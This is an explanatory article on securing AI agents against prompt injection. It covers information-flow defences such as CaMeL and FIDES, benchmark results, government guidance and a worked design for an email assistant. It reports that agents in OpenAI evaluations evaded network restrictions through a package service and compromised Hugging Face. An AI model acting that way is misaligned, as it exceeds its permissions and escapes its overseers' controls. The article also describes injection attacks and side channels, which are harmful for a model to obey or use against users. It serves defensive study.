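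This holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the interpreter works correctly, and the tags and policies are right. Narisetty and colleagues argue that all such systems depend on the initial tagging of data by origin, and they found this step under-specified in every system they surveyed. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats it as the user's own. Cline's developers made a similar mistake when they put issue titles into the prompt. If they had moved that workflow to CaMeL with the same prompt, the privileged model would have read each title as part of a trusted request.

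Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date. A company might protect outgoing email and forget that a calendar invitation can send the same text to the same stranger. Willison, who has spent two decades in application security, is wary of any system that makes ordinary users think about policies. He also expects people who see frequent approval requests to start agreeing to everything, a problem the CaMeL paper acknowledges.

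CaMeL's policies examine one call at a time, which makes some rules hard to express. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing, a rule that no single call breaks. CaMeL also checks a call only when the plan reaches it. If a plan ends by disconnecting a computer from the network without the approval company policy requires, the agent may carry out a long analysis before CaMeL refuses that step.

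Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan before any tool runs. It converts the plan into a map of all the paths that the program could take and tests rules such as this one:

AG(send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule lets the agent send money only if neither the recipient nor the amount comes from an untrusted source. When a plan fails, the checker produces a path that breaks the rule, and the planning model uses it to write a better plan. The method assumes that loops can run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a plan that would have been safe.

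CaMeL explicitly does not try to prevent harm done by text alone. A summary can repeat false figures from an email, and an injection can make the quarantined model write a misleading summary of an accurate email. The software delivers either summary to the user, who may act on it.

Information can also leak through an agent's behaviour, which security engineers call a side channel. For example, if a plan contacts an outside website only when a private figure exceeds some limit, the site's owner learns something about the figure from the visit itself, even though the request may contain no private data. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels that work against its own system, one through indirect dependencies like this and one through errors that an attacker can provoke.

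### Results on AgentDojo

Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 security tests across a simulated office, a Slack workspace, a travel service and a bank. Narisetty and colleagues summarize the paper's main results, which are for OpenAI's o3 model. CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the injections it is designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

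Some of that cost is avoidable. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper. It could also run on the user's computer, and then the company that hosts the planning model would never receive the user's emails and files.

The loss can be larger than seven percentage points with other models. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model. CaMeL again stopped every attack, while 41.5% succeeded against the undefended agent. But CaMeL completed only 30.9% of tasks, half of the undefended agent's 61.9%. To save money, the researchers had cut the planning model's attempts from ten to three. This explains little of the gap, because they report that CaMeL completed only about 35% of tasks in the original paper. The gap is probably more because CaMeL requires the planning model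 to write a working program for data it has never seen, which weaker models do badly.

### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

Some tasks are hard to plan in advance however good the model is. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, define the difference exactly. Let A(d) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored emails, files and other data are d. A task is data independent if at least one sequence works for all possible data:

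⋂ A(d) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible d

Sending a colleague a fixed reminder is a data-independent task, while completing today's entries in a to-do app is data dependent because the right actions depend on the entries.

CaMeL can handle some data-dependent tasks because its plans can contain variables and conditions. For example, a plan can have the agent add a meeting to the calendar if an email is a meeting request. But it cannot cover a to-do list whose entries could be any task. Hu and colleagues tested a stricter separation on 232 software bugs, treating the bug reports as untrusted. An undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, while a two-model agent whose privileged model received nothing from the reports fixed none.

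Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time, so it can respond to what it finds. It gives each piece of data an integrity label, which records how far the system trusts it, and a confidentiality label. The model's context takes on the most restrictive labels of everything in it. FIDES hides restricted results in variables so that they don't tighten the context's labels unnecessarily. If the planning model needs information about a hidden result, it can query a quarantined model and specify the form of the answer, such as yes or no. An attacker may be able to choose the answer, but cannot fit a new instruction into it.

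With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded again without the policy checks, so hiding data was not enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. Its extra machinery led it to complete 6.3% fewer tasks when the checks were off.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues take the stricter position that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they propose narrower agents. Willison describes an example in which a separate sub-agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. The system then collects the relevant files and sends them.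 A malicious file can get itself included, but instructions in it can't make the system do anything else.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) loosens the two-model pattern in another way, by giving tools to the quarantined model. After that model reads untrusted data, the labels limit which tool calls it can still make.

Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, lets a small amount of free text through. One agent reads the untrusted material and sends short hints to another, which never sees the material but can act. With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent. A standard set of attacks succeeded in 97.0% of cases against the undefended agent and in none against Twin Agent. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run.

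A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, whereas 100 keyboard characters can carry more than 600. Hu and colleagues tested this risk with an adaptive attack that took complete control of the reading agent. In 57 of the 232 cases, a malicious hint got past the filter at least once, and in 11 (4.7%) the other agent carried out the harmful action. They reran each of those 11 attacks five times, and none succeeded again. They offer no formal guarantee. Their design relies on short texts rarely misleading a strong model, whereas CaMeL avoids relying on the model's resistance.

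### Why labels spread

Systems that track data by label tend to restrict more and more of it as they run. Costa and colleagues describe a confidentiality label that lists a document's permitted readers. If an agent combines two documents, only people who may read both should see the result. Suppose Ana, Bob and Chen may read the first document, and Bob, Chen and Dita may read the second. A summary of both can go only to Bob and Chen. If the agent adds a third document that only Ana and Bob may read, the summary can go only to Bob. If it then adds a fourth that Bob may not read, nobody may receive the summary.

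Trust shrinks in the same way. If an agent reads one outside email, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a strict policy will block every sensitive action for the rest of the session. The email may not have influenced those actions, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that software cannot yet determine whether it did. A model mixes everything in its context, so the system has to assume that each output depends on every input.

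CaMeL slows this spread by labelling each variable separately. *The LLMbda Calculus* illustrates the advantage with a rule that an email's subject and body must come from trusted sources. CaMeL can satisfy the rule when the planning model wrote both before seeing any outside text. An ordinary agent that has read something untrusted would always fail it.

In a simulation for *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) found that dividing work among several agents can also slow the spread. They generated tasks of 20 tool calls and measured the share of calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran after an agent had received some. With five agents and four sensitive calls, that share was about five percentage points higher than in the ideal layout when messages went through a central coordinator, because the coordinator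 picked up the labels of everything it passed on. Direct links between agents avoided this. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents lowered the share in every layout, but it widened the gap between the ideal layout and the less connected ones.

Adding agents also helped, but each link between them is another channel to monitor, and connecting every pair takes 10 links for five agents and 190 for 20. Even the ideal layout did not stop the labels from spreading. The simulation used no language model and counted restricted calls, not failed tasks, so it shows which layouts are better but not how much work a real company would lose.

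Memory extends the problem across sessions. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. A fraudster has put a false account number on the invoice. SPA makes a complete plan for each request, as CaMeL does, and stores results with their labels. On Tuesday the planning model receives a description of the stored invoice but not its contents. When the plan runs, the account number still has its label from Monday, so the payment tool can reject it as untrusted.

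With these checks on, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% did on a version with several requests in a row. But the checks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. On AgentDojo it finished 29.0% of them, compared with 53.0% without the checks, and on the longer version 35.3%, compared with 62.5%. Girrens and Wang attribute this drop mainly to legitimate tasks that need outside data for a sensitive action. For example, the rule that blocks a fraudulent invoice also blocks a real supplier's invoice, because both come from outside.

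### Controlled exceptions

The owner of such a system has to allow exceptions to make it useful again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two established kinds. Declassification releases particular secret information, for example by letting an agent tell a customer the delivery date from an internal record. Endorsement lets the system treat particular untrusted data as trusted for one purpose, for example by accepting an invoice's account number once it matches the number on file for that supplier.

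Every exception also gives attackers a way through. If the delivery date is a free-text field, someone may be able to put other information in it. If a user approves the exceptions, an attacker can try to make a bad request look routine, and a user who approves 50 requests a day will probably not study each one. The safest exceptions are narrow, and ordinary software can check them against a record the attacker cannot change. They also take the most work, because someone has to foresee each case.

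### An adaptive test of a related defence

The results for CaMeL, FIDES and SPA come mostly from fixed sets of attacks, which had also made the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke look stronger than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out this weakness and ran an adaptive test on one system-level defence, Progent. They did not test CaMeL. Progent checks each tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. A language model writes those rules and can loosen them while the agent works, and the adaptive attack tried to get that model to permit a harmful action.

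The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on a selection of AgentDojo tasks. The table shows averages over three runs.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Successful attacks, Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Successful attacks, office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
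| Tasks completed under attack, average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one, whereas adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most trained models and filters. But this attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action as routine also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They tried only one type of adaptive attack, and it did not keep entirely to actions the rules already allowed. The office tasks don't test Progent, because the small model ignored those injections even without a defence.

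The test therefore somewhat supports the idea that fixed checks are harder to beat than filters, but it did not measure how well CaMeL resists a determined attacker. Such an attacker could look for a gap in the policies, a side channel or a tired user instead of trying to fool the interpreter. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

### Use in products

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers who build agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent much like Cline's, which can read public GitHub issues, post comments, and read and write files. The tool that fetches an issue labels its text as untrusted. The software then refuses to write a file, even if the text misleads the model. The agent may open a private file, but it cannot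 post a public comment afterward. A developer can have the software ask a person to approve the file write or the public comment instead of refusing it.

Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* justifies this approach by noting that whatever an agent can do at its user's request, it can also do through a model's mistake or an attacker's injection. The labels would therefore also stop some accidents, such as an agent posting private data when no outsider is involved.

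Microsoft acknowledges gaps in the release. Developers must label each data source themselves, and the software treats unlabeled data as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the protection without warning. Once untrusted text enters the context, the rest of the run stays untrusted unless the developer removes that text. Approval requests show only part of the reason for a refusal. Microsoft advises developers to do without FIDES if their agent has no privileged tools and the worst outcome is a wrong answer.

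The feature is for agents that developers build themselves, so its release does not show that Microsoft's own assistants, such as Copilot, work this way. The defenses also differ in how easily they can be added to an existing agent. In Narisetty and colleagues' comparison, CaMeL requires developers to rewrite the agent and FIDES requires them to adopt its planner, while Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Progent protects less, however, because it checks what a call contains but not where the contents came from. In the meeting notes example, it could block an address that its rules forbid, but it could not determine whether a permitted address came from the user or from the notes.

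## The British government's guidance, applied to an email assistant

CaMeL and FIDES are for developers who can change how an agent works internally. An organisation that buys an assistant, or assembles one from existing parts, has to decide what to let it read and do. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published advice on this several times since December 2025.

### The advice of December 2025

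David C's post for the agency, the source of the CV example, ends with practical recommendations. Since he expects no complete cure for prompt injection, he tells organisations to reduce its likelihood and impact. His advice, which he aligns with a European baseline standard for AI security, has five parts:

1. Make people aware of the problem. Even experienced web developers often misunderstand prompt injection, and whoever answers for a system's risks needs to know that no product will remove this one.
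2. Design the system so that ordinary software, with no model involved, limits its actions. Trying to keep malicious text away from the model is not enough.
3. Make attacks harder, for example by putting outside text between tags that mark it as data.
4. Monitor the system closely enough to notice an attack while the attacker is still refining it.
5. Decline uses that cannot tolerate the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place.

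David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can reword the phrases. He also tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their own products reduce it. Persistent attackers have beaten most filters and most models trained to resist them, so it matters most to limit what a system can do and to be willing to rule out some uses.

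### What later guidance added

In May 2026, the NCSC and agencies from the United States, Canada and New Zealand co-wrote the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies are stricter than the December post, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since dropping or simplifying the task may be safer.

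The NCSC published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents did things nobody had authorised. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that the agency advises organisations to first decide how much autonomy the job needs and write down which actions are forbidden. They should always run the agent in a sandbox and not rely solely on the safeguards built into the model. The agency also warns that an agent may lose a restriction when software compresses its context, as Yue's agent probably did, and suggests repeating critical instructions.

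The May guidance rules out sensitive work for now, whereas the August advice matches the controls to the risk and recommends an isolated, disconnected environment for particularly high-risk activities. In his post, David C expects some uses to remain unsuitable whatever the controls, which someone who read only the August advice might not realize.

In the United States, NIST launched a programme for agent standards in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes an approach based on industry-led standards and open protocols. ExecutiveGov lists research on agents' security and identity among the programme's three priorities and reports that NIST plans to issue guidance as the work proceeds. NIST has also proposed "control overlays", which adapt its general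 catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. This work may eventually give buyers a common standard to ask for, but a company setting up an assistant now needs more specific advice.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, gives more specific advice in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, although the cheat sheet covers coding agents. It notes that many developers let their agents run with the developer's full permissions and without asking for confirmation. Two of its recommendations apply equally to email. Developers should treat one agent's output as untrusted input to another, and should protect the files that hold an agent's standing instructions as carefully as any other security setting.

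### An assistant that reads, searches, drafts and sends

Suppose Nadia manages orders at a furniture company and has an assistant that can read her mail, search the files she can open, draft replies and send them. It also keeps notes from one session to the next. Before choosing any safeguards, the company can list everyone who is able to put text in front of it:

- Nadia does so with every request, which may include text she has pasted from somewhere else.
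- The developer and the suppliers of the tools write the system prompt and the tool descriptions.
- Colleagues write internal emails and shared documents.
- Anyone who knows or guesses Nadia's address can send her a subject line, a message and an attachment.
- Other outsiders reach the assistant indirectly, when a colleague forwards their message or saves their document in a shared folder.
- The assistant's own notes may repeat something that any of these people wrote.

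The company can then apply David C's advice to assume that an attacker has direct access to the tools.

| Tool | What Nadia wants from it | The worst an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Find and summarise messages | Collect confidential conversations and password-reset links |
| Search files | Look up orders and contracts | Gather contracts and staff records in the context window |
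| Draft replies | Save typing | Put a false bank account number in a reply that Nadia sends without checking |
| Send mail | Deal with routine messages | Send those records to a stranger, or tell a colleague in Nadia's name to make a payment |
| Keep notes | Remember her preferences | Store an instruction that affects every later session |

Sending is the most dangerous tool because it completes the lethal trifecta and Nadia can't take a message back. Reading and searching are dangerous mainly when the assistant also has a way to send the results out.

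The permissions behind each tool matter as much as the tool. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners cite an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of overly broad permissions. Nadia's assistant needs access only to her mailbox and perhaps the order folder, not to staff records. Limiting its access this way would remove some entries from the last column of the table before anyone had to judge a message.

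### Privileges that fall with each message

For the design, David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company would not let a stranger use its privileged tools, so a model reading a stranger's email should not have access to them either.

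Read strictly, the rule has a simple mathematical form. Let P(x) be the set of things that person x may do. If Nadia's assistant has read text by people a, b and c during a session, it may do only what all of them may do:

P(Nadia) ∩ P(a) ∩ P(b) ∩ P(c)

Reading more text can only shrink this set. If a colleague forwards a stranger's message, the stranger's rights apply, because the stranger wrote part of what the model reads.

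The table applies the rule to a message from a stranger.

| Tool | Before the assistant opens the message | Afterwards | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Any message Nadia could read | Only the message already open | The stranger may not read her mailbox |
| Search files | The folders the company has allowed | Off | The stranger may not see internal files |
| Draft replies | On | On, in plain text, with a label naming the sender | The stranger can already put words in front of Nadia by writing to her |
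| Send mail | On, for recipients Nadia has named | Off, so Nadia sends the draft herself | The stranger may not write in her name |
| Keep notes | On | Off | The stranger may not change the assistant's instructions |

The timing of this change is easy to get wrong. Strangers write the subject lines in a list of new mail, and at Cline a title was enough to misdirect an agent. If the assistant reads that list, its privileges should drop immediately. Alternatively, the software could show the list to Nadia and pass the model only the message she picks.

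Switching off tools also doesn't remove what the assistant has already read. If it read contracts before opening the stranger's message, the contracts are still in its context window, and details from them could end up in the draft. The assistant should therefore open outside mail in a new session that contains nothing private.

The rule makes the assistant less convenient for Nadia. If a customer writes to ask when a table will arrive, the assistant can't search the order records after reading the question. But the customer has a right to know the delivery date of their own order. The assistant could extract the order number, and ordinary software could look up the order. The software would put the date in the draft only if the order belonged to the sender's address, so customers couldn't get information about someone else's order.

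This depends on knowing who sent the message. Mail systems can often verify which domain it came from, but not whether a thief has taken over the sender's account. For important requests, such as a change of delivery address, the company needs a check that does not rely on email.

Even with the rule, a stranger could supply false information that ends up in a draft, and the assistant could misread Nadia's own request when no outsider is involved. Limits that always apply, such as a maximum number of messages per hour, would reduce the damage from those mistakes.

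### A reference monitor around an untrusted model

Something outside the model has to enforce the rule. If the system prompt merely asks the model to give up its tools after reading a stranger's email, the email can include text meant to persuade the model to keep them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes treating the model as an operating system treats an ordinary program, which may request anything but gets only what the system allows. Pirch and colleagues draw the same comparison in more detail, likening the model to an untrusted user, the software that runs the agent to the operating system's core, and the tools to the controlled requests through which programs reach files and networks.

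A reference monitor is software outside the model that checks every requested action against a policy before it runs. For Nadia's assistant, the policy for sending mail might be:

send allowed ⇔ (Nadia named the recipient) ∧ (the recipient may read every attachment) ∧ (no outsider's text is in the session)

The monitor can check all three conditions without a model if the software keeps accurate records of who may read each file and whose text the session contains. Only Nadia, an administrator or the developer may change the policy. An email that claims to grant the assistant an exception has no effect, because the monitor does not take its rules from email.

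The monitor must also check every route to the same result, which security engineers call complete mediation. A contract, for example, can be sent through a shared link or a calendar invitation as well as by email. The monitor must also repeat the check at each request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a support agent that relied on permissions granted at start-up, so an attacker who compromised one component could use account functions that should have needed fresh approval.

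A sandbox limits what the agent can reach if a check is missing. The assistant could run on an isolated machine that connects only to the mail server, the file store and the model. A separate program could hold the passwords, as in GitHub's workflow design. Turner reports that the NCSC ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale that starts at unrestricted access. At the highest level, the model runs on the organisation's own hardware and there is no external connection. An assistant that exchanges mail with customers can hardly work at that level, but it doesn't need to browse the web.

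All of this security depends on the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly, which here include the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the monitor. The paper recommends keeping these parts small and building them to withstand attack by the model, since a misled model may try to change them. The assistant should therefore have no way to edit its own policy.

In the May guidance, the agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy and having several agents approve actions of moderate risk. This recommendation does not fit well with this design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that a language model makes an unpredictable monitor, because an attacker can write text that misleads it as well. A second model may catch some bad requests, but it should only be able to refuse actions, not to allow any that the fixed policy forbids.

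### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

To support its case, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven attacks that security researchers demonstrated against real products. In most of them, text from an outsider led an agent to expose private data or run commands. The paper assesses each attack against five principles:

- least privilege
- tamper resistance, which means that nobody can alter the trusted computing base
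- complete mediation
- secure information flow, which means that sensitive data cannot reach places where it does not belong
- allowance for human weakness, which means that the design expects people to approve or configure things wrongly

| Attack | Least privilege | Tamper resistance | Complete mediation | Information flow | Human weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot, data theft | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
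| Devin, exposed ports | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| ChatGPT, long-term memory | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| Amp, running commands | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | – |
| DeepSeek, account takeover | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | – |
| ChatGPT Operator, prompt injection | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| Devin, leaked secrets | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Cursor ("AgentFlayer") | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
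| Claude Code, data theft | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |

A tick means that the attack broke the principle. All eleven attacks broke secure information flow, and six broke least privilege. According to the paper's written descriptions, the ChatGPT memory attack also broke least privilege, and the Cursor attack also broke tamper resistance and complete mediation, but the table omits these violations.

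The paper calls the attacks representative, but ten of the eleven come from researcher Johann Rehberger's blog, which is also listed as an affiliation on the paper. Many of his demonstrations involve stealing data, which helps explain why every row has a tick for information flow. A collection of accidents, such as the deletion at PocketOS, would probably have a different pattern of ticks.

The analysis also looks back at known attacks, so it shows which principle would have helped, but not that anyone could have applied it without making the product much less useful. For several of the attacks, the paper describes the necessary defence as an open problem. For example, it suggests that Copilot should require approval whenever it accesses sensitive data, but says that its proposed defences for Copilot would give incomplete guarantees.

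The table is still a useful checklist for Nadia's company. The company can ask whether the assistant has permissions it doesn't need, whether it can change its own settings or notes, whether any outgoing route bypasses the monitor, and what happens when Nadia clicks "approve" without reading.

### Policies for open-ended work

Checking a policy is easy once somebody has written it, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that writing one is much harder for an agent than for an ordinary app. A phone app's developer knows what the app is for and can ask for a fixed set of permissions at installation, but an agent's job changes with each request. If Nadia asks her assistant to "sort out the Hartley order before Friday", nobody has specified which files the assistant needs or whom it may write to.

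A request may also contain words that software can't evaluate. "Don't share anything sensitive" is clear enough to a colleague, but a monitor needs a list of sensitive files or a test for recognising them. The monitor also works with individual tool calls, which may reveal little about their purpose. A call to open a spreadsheet looks the same whether the assistant is checking a delivery date or collecting customers' addresses.

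A language model could translate Nadia's request into formal rules. A correct translation would allow an action exactly when her request, properly understood, allows it, in every situation the assistant might meet. Nobody can fully check that, because her words are ambiguous. The paper identifies three problems for research: defining the terms that requests leave vague, making the comparison between request and rules reliable enough to be useful, and limiting how far the rules can depart from the request.

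Until researchers solve these problems, a company can write fixed policies for narrow jobs, such as replying to questions about existing orders, but not for broad ones like "Deal with my inbox."

The paper also answers two objections to its approach. One is that developers should instead train better models, which already resist many attacks and avoid the overhead of external controls. The paper replies that a model has to interpret ambiguous instructions before it can decide what they authorise, and that a small change in an attacker's wording can change the result. A monitor checks the action itself, so the model's interpretation doesn't decide whether the action runs. This reply is convincing for actions that a rule can describe, such as sending a file to a new address, but less so for a misleading summary, which no rule about tools would block.

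The other objection is that a sufficiently capable model will find a way out of any sandbox. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives this some support. Agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations used a shared software package service to communicate between runs that should have been separate and to get around network restrictions. They compromised Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without direction from an outside attacker.

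The paper attributes the failure to incomplete protection. OpenAI had restricted direct connections, but the package service could make requests on the agents' behalf, which made it a confused deputy. Explicit policies help a company repair such a gap because people can read the rules, test them against a specification, and tighten them without permitting anything previously forbidden. Training offers no such guarantee, as the SecAlign results showed. But the paper concedes that complete protection is hard to build, and it does not show that engineers will find every indirect route before a capable agent does. Nadia's assistant has fewer routes to check because it needs no shell and no general internet access.

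### When human approval helps

Human approval can cover some decisions that no fixed policy anticipates. The NCSC's interim advice, as Turner describes it, distinguishes three arrangements: a person approves each action beforehand, a person watches and can intervene, or the agent runs without human review. Nadia could use more than one, for example by approving messages to new customers herself and having someone monitor the assistant's searches of the order folder.

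Human approval works best when the action is rare and hard to reverse, and when the person approving it can see what will happen and has the authority to decide. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend it for actions such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged an action as harmless would also decide that nobody needed to check it.

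Fatigue is the best-known reason approvals fail, and Willison expected it among CaMeL's users too. If the software asks Nadia only about messages with new outside recipients or unusual attachments, she might see three requests a day instead of one for each of the 60 messages her assistant prepares, and read them properly. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says that approvals people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". It also says that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel.

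Even an attentive person can approve a harmful email if the request describes it unclearly. "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives Nadia almost no basis for a decision. A better request would show the full address, whether she has written to it before, the names of the attachments, and whose messages the assistant had read before proposing the email. The software should take these details from the tool call itself, because if the model writes the description, an attacker who has misled the model can make a theft sound like routine correspondence.

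In published attacks, data leaked through actions that developers had exempted from approval, or because users had turned approval off. Nadia's company should test the exemptions as carefully as the approvals, and let only an administrator change them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against asking users for confirmation each time an agent opens a new page, since they may lack the expertise or patience to judge the risk. If an action should never happen, such as sending staff records outside the company, the monitor should block it without asking anyone.

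### What to log and what suggests probing

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including everything the model reads and writes as well as its tool calls. Turner adds network traffic and access records from the sandbox, and the NCSC wants logs that nobody can alter where possible. For Nadia's assistant, a useful record of each session would contain:

- Nadia's request, and every message and file that entered the context window, with its author
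- each tool call with its full inputs, including calls that failed
- the monitor's decision on each call and the rule it applied
- what Nadia saw when she approved something, and how long she took to answer
- every change to the assistant's notes, permissions and settings

The assistant should have its own identity in these records, unlike agents on the Azure DevOps server, whose actions appeared under the user's name. The logs contain private emails, so the company needs to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. The Frontier Model Forum lists monitoring that respects users' privacy among the problems that still need research.

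Failed calls deserve particular attention. David C expects attackers to need several attempts before an injection works, so failures may reveal an attack at an early stage. The reference monitor helps here, because every refusal leaves a record. Some patterns should prompt an investigation:

- The monitor repeatedly refuses actions after the assistant opens mail from the same sender.
- Several new senders write messages with similar wording, and the assistant behaves oddly after each one.
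- The assistant tries to search files or send mail when Nadia asked only for a summary.
- It tries to write to an address that appears nowhere in her request.
- Its notes change during a session that involved outside mail.
- Its stated plan does not match its actions.

A single failed call is usually weak evidence of an attack, since files move and servers go down. The company could distinguish most accidents from probing by grouping failures by the sender whose text the assistant had just read. If an attacker has practised elsewhere and succeeds at the first attempt, the logs will mainly help the company work out what it lost.

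The NCSC suggests that organisations may want to run new agents only during office hours at first, when people can watch them, and add nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* mentions that agents can act faster than people can review their actions. Limiting how many messages the assistant may send per hour would give a person time to react.

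### First steps after a suspected hijack

If Nadia notices a message she did not write, the company should already have named somebody who can stop the assistant without asking for permission. Turner quotes the NCSC's advice that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug". The agency and its partners recommend testing the response in advance. A sensible order would be:

1. Stop the assistant. Closing its window may not be enough, so the company should also cut its network access and its connection to the model.
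2. Revoke its credentials, including any open sessions and the permission that lets it use Nadia's mailbox, and then try them to make sure they no longer work. Cline's mistake with its npm token shows why the test is necessary.
3. Save the logs and a copy of the assistant's notes before anyone cleans up.
4. Inspect its memory, meaning its notes, its instruction files and any tasks it has scheduled. An injected sentence left there would take effect again at the next start.
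5. Use the logs to find the message that started the incident and everything the assistant read, sent or changed afterwards. Other employees may have received the same message.
6. Warn the people whose data left the company and anyone who received a false message in Nadia's name.

As at PocketOS, the assistant's account of what happened is poor evidence. The company should restart the assistant from a version it knows to be clean, with new credentials, and give it fewer permissions until the company understands how the attack worked.

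### Whether to deploy such an agent at all

Some researchers think that no amount of monitoring makes agents suitable for sensitive work. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, had agents from Anthropic and OpenAI check untrusted code for security problems, a use that companies often advertise. Text in the code could make the agents run an attacker's commands on the user's machine, despite their existing safeguards.

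The institute concludes that agents are unfit for safety-critical and national security uses, because a model cannot distinguish untrusted data from safe instructions. It expects the same flaw to cause difficulty for companies that only limit an agent's autonomy. It also does not trust human oversight in fast-moving work, where people tend to accept what a machine proposes.

| | NCSC | *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* | AI Now Institute |
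|---|---|---|---|
| Main recommendation | Reduce the risk, watch for attacks and decline uses that cannot tolerate what remains | Treat the model as untrusted and enforce security in the system around it | Keep agents out of cyber defence, national security and critical infrastructure |
| View of better-trained models | Helpful, but unable to remove the risk | Helpful, but unsafe as the only defence | Unable to fix the flaw |
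| Likely advice on Nadia's assistant | Let it draft replies to outside mail, but not send them or search files | Add a monitor, a sandbox and tracking of data | Do not let it read outside mail while it can reach critical systems |
| Main weakness | The organisation must judge its own tolerance for risk | Nobody can yet write reliable policies for open-ended tasks | One demonstration cannot show that every design will fail |

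All three positions assume that a model cannot guarantee its own security, but they differ on how far other software can make up for this. The institute's experiment is good evidence against relying on the safeguards that came with those agents, but it did not test an agent whose every action had to pass a strict external monitor. The case for such monitors is also incomplete, since the Hugging Face breach showed that a single shared service can undermine one.

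The institute's advice is also broader than its headline. It recommends against any agent that reads untrusted data and has access to security-critical environments, which it says can include remote services. Read literally, this could cover an ordinary email assistant. However, the institute says it is concerned with defence and infrastructure, and a furniture company's order folder is neither.

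AI companies have publicly taken a position closer to the NCSC's. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that agents should not rely on detecting attacks, and it recommends restricting their tools and data with fixed controls. For an email agent, it suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, limiting access to the inbox or allowing the agent to write only to approved recipients. But it argues that fixed controls alone may make agents less useful than people want, and it leaves deployers to weigh usability against security. Vendors' products reflect this compromise. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, Anthropic's Claude Code combines a model that assesses actions with permission rules and an optional sandbox.

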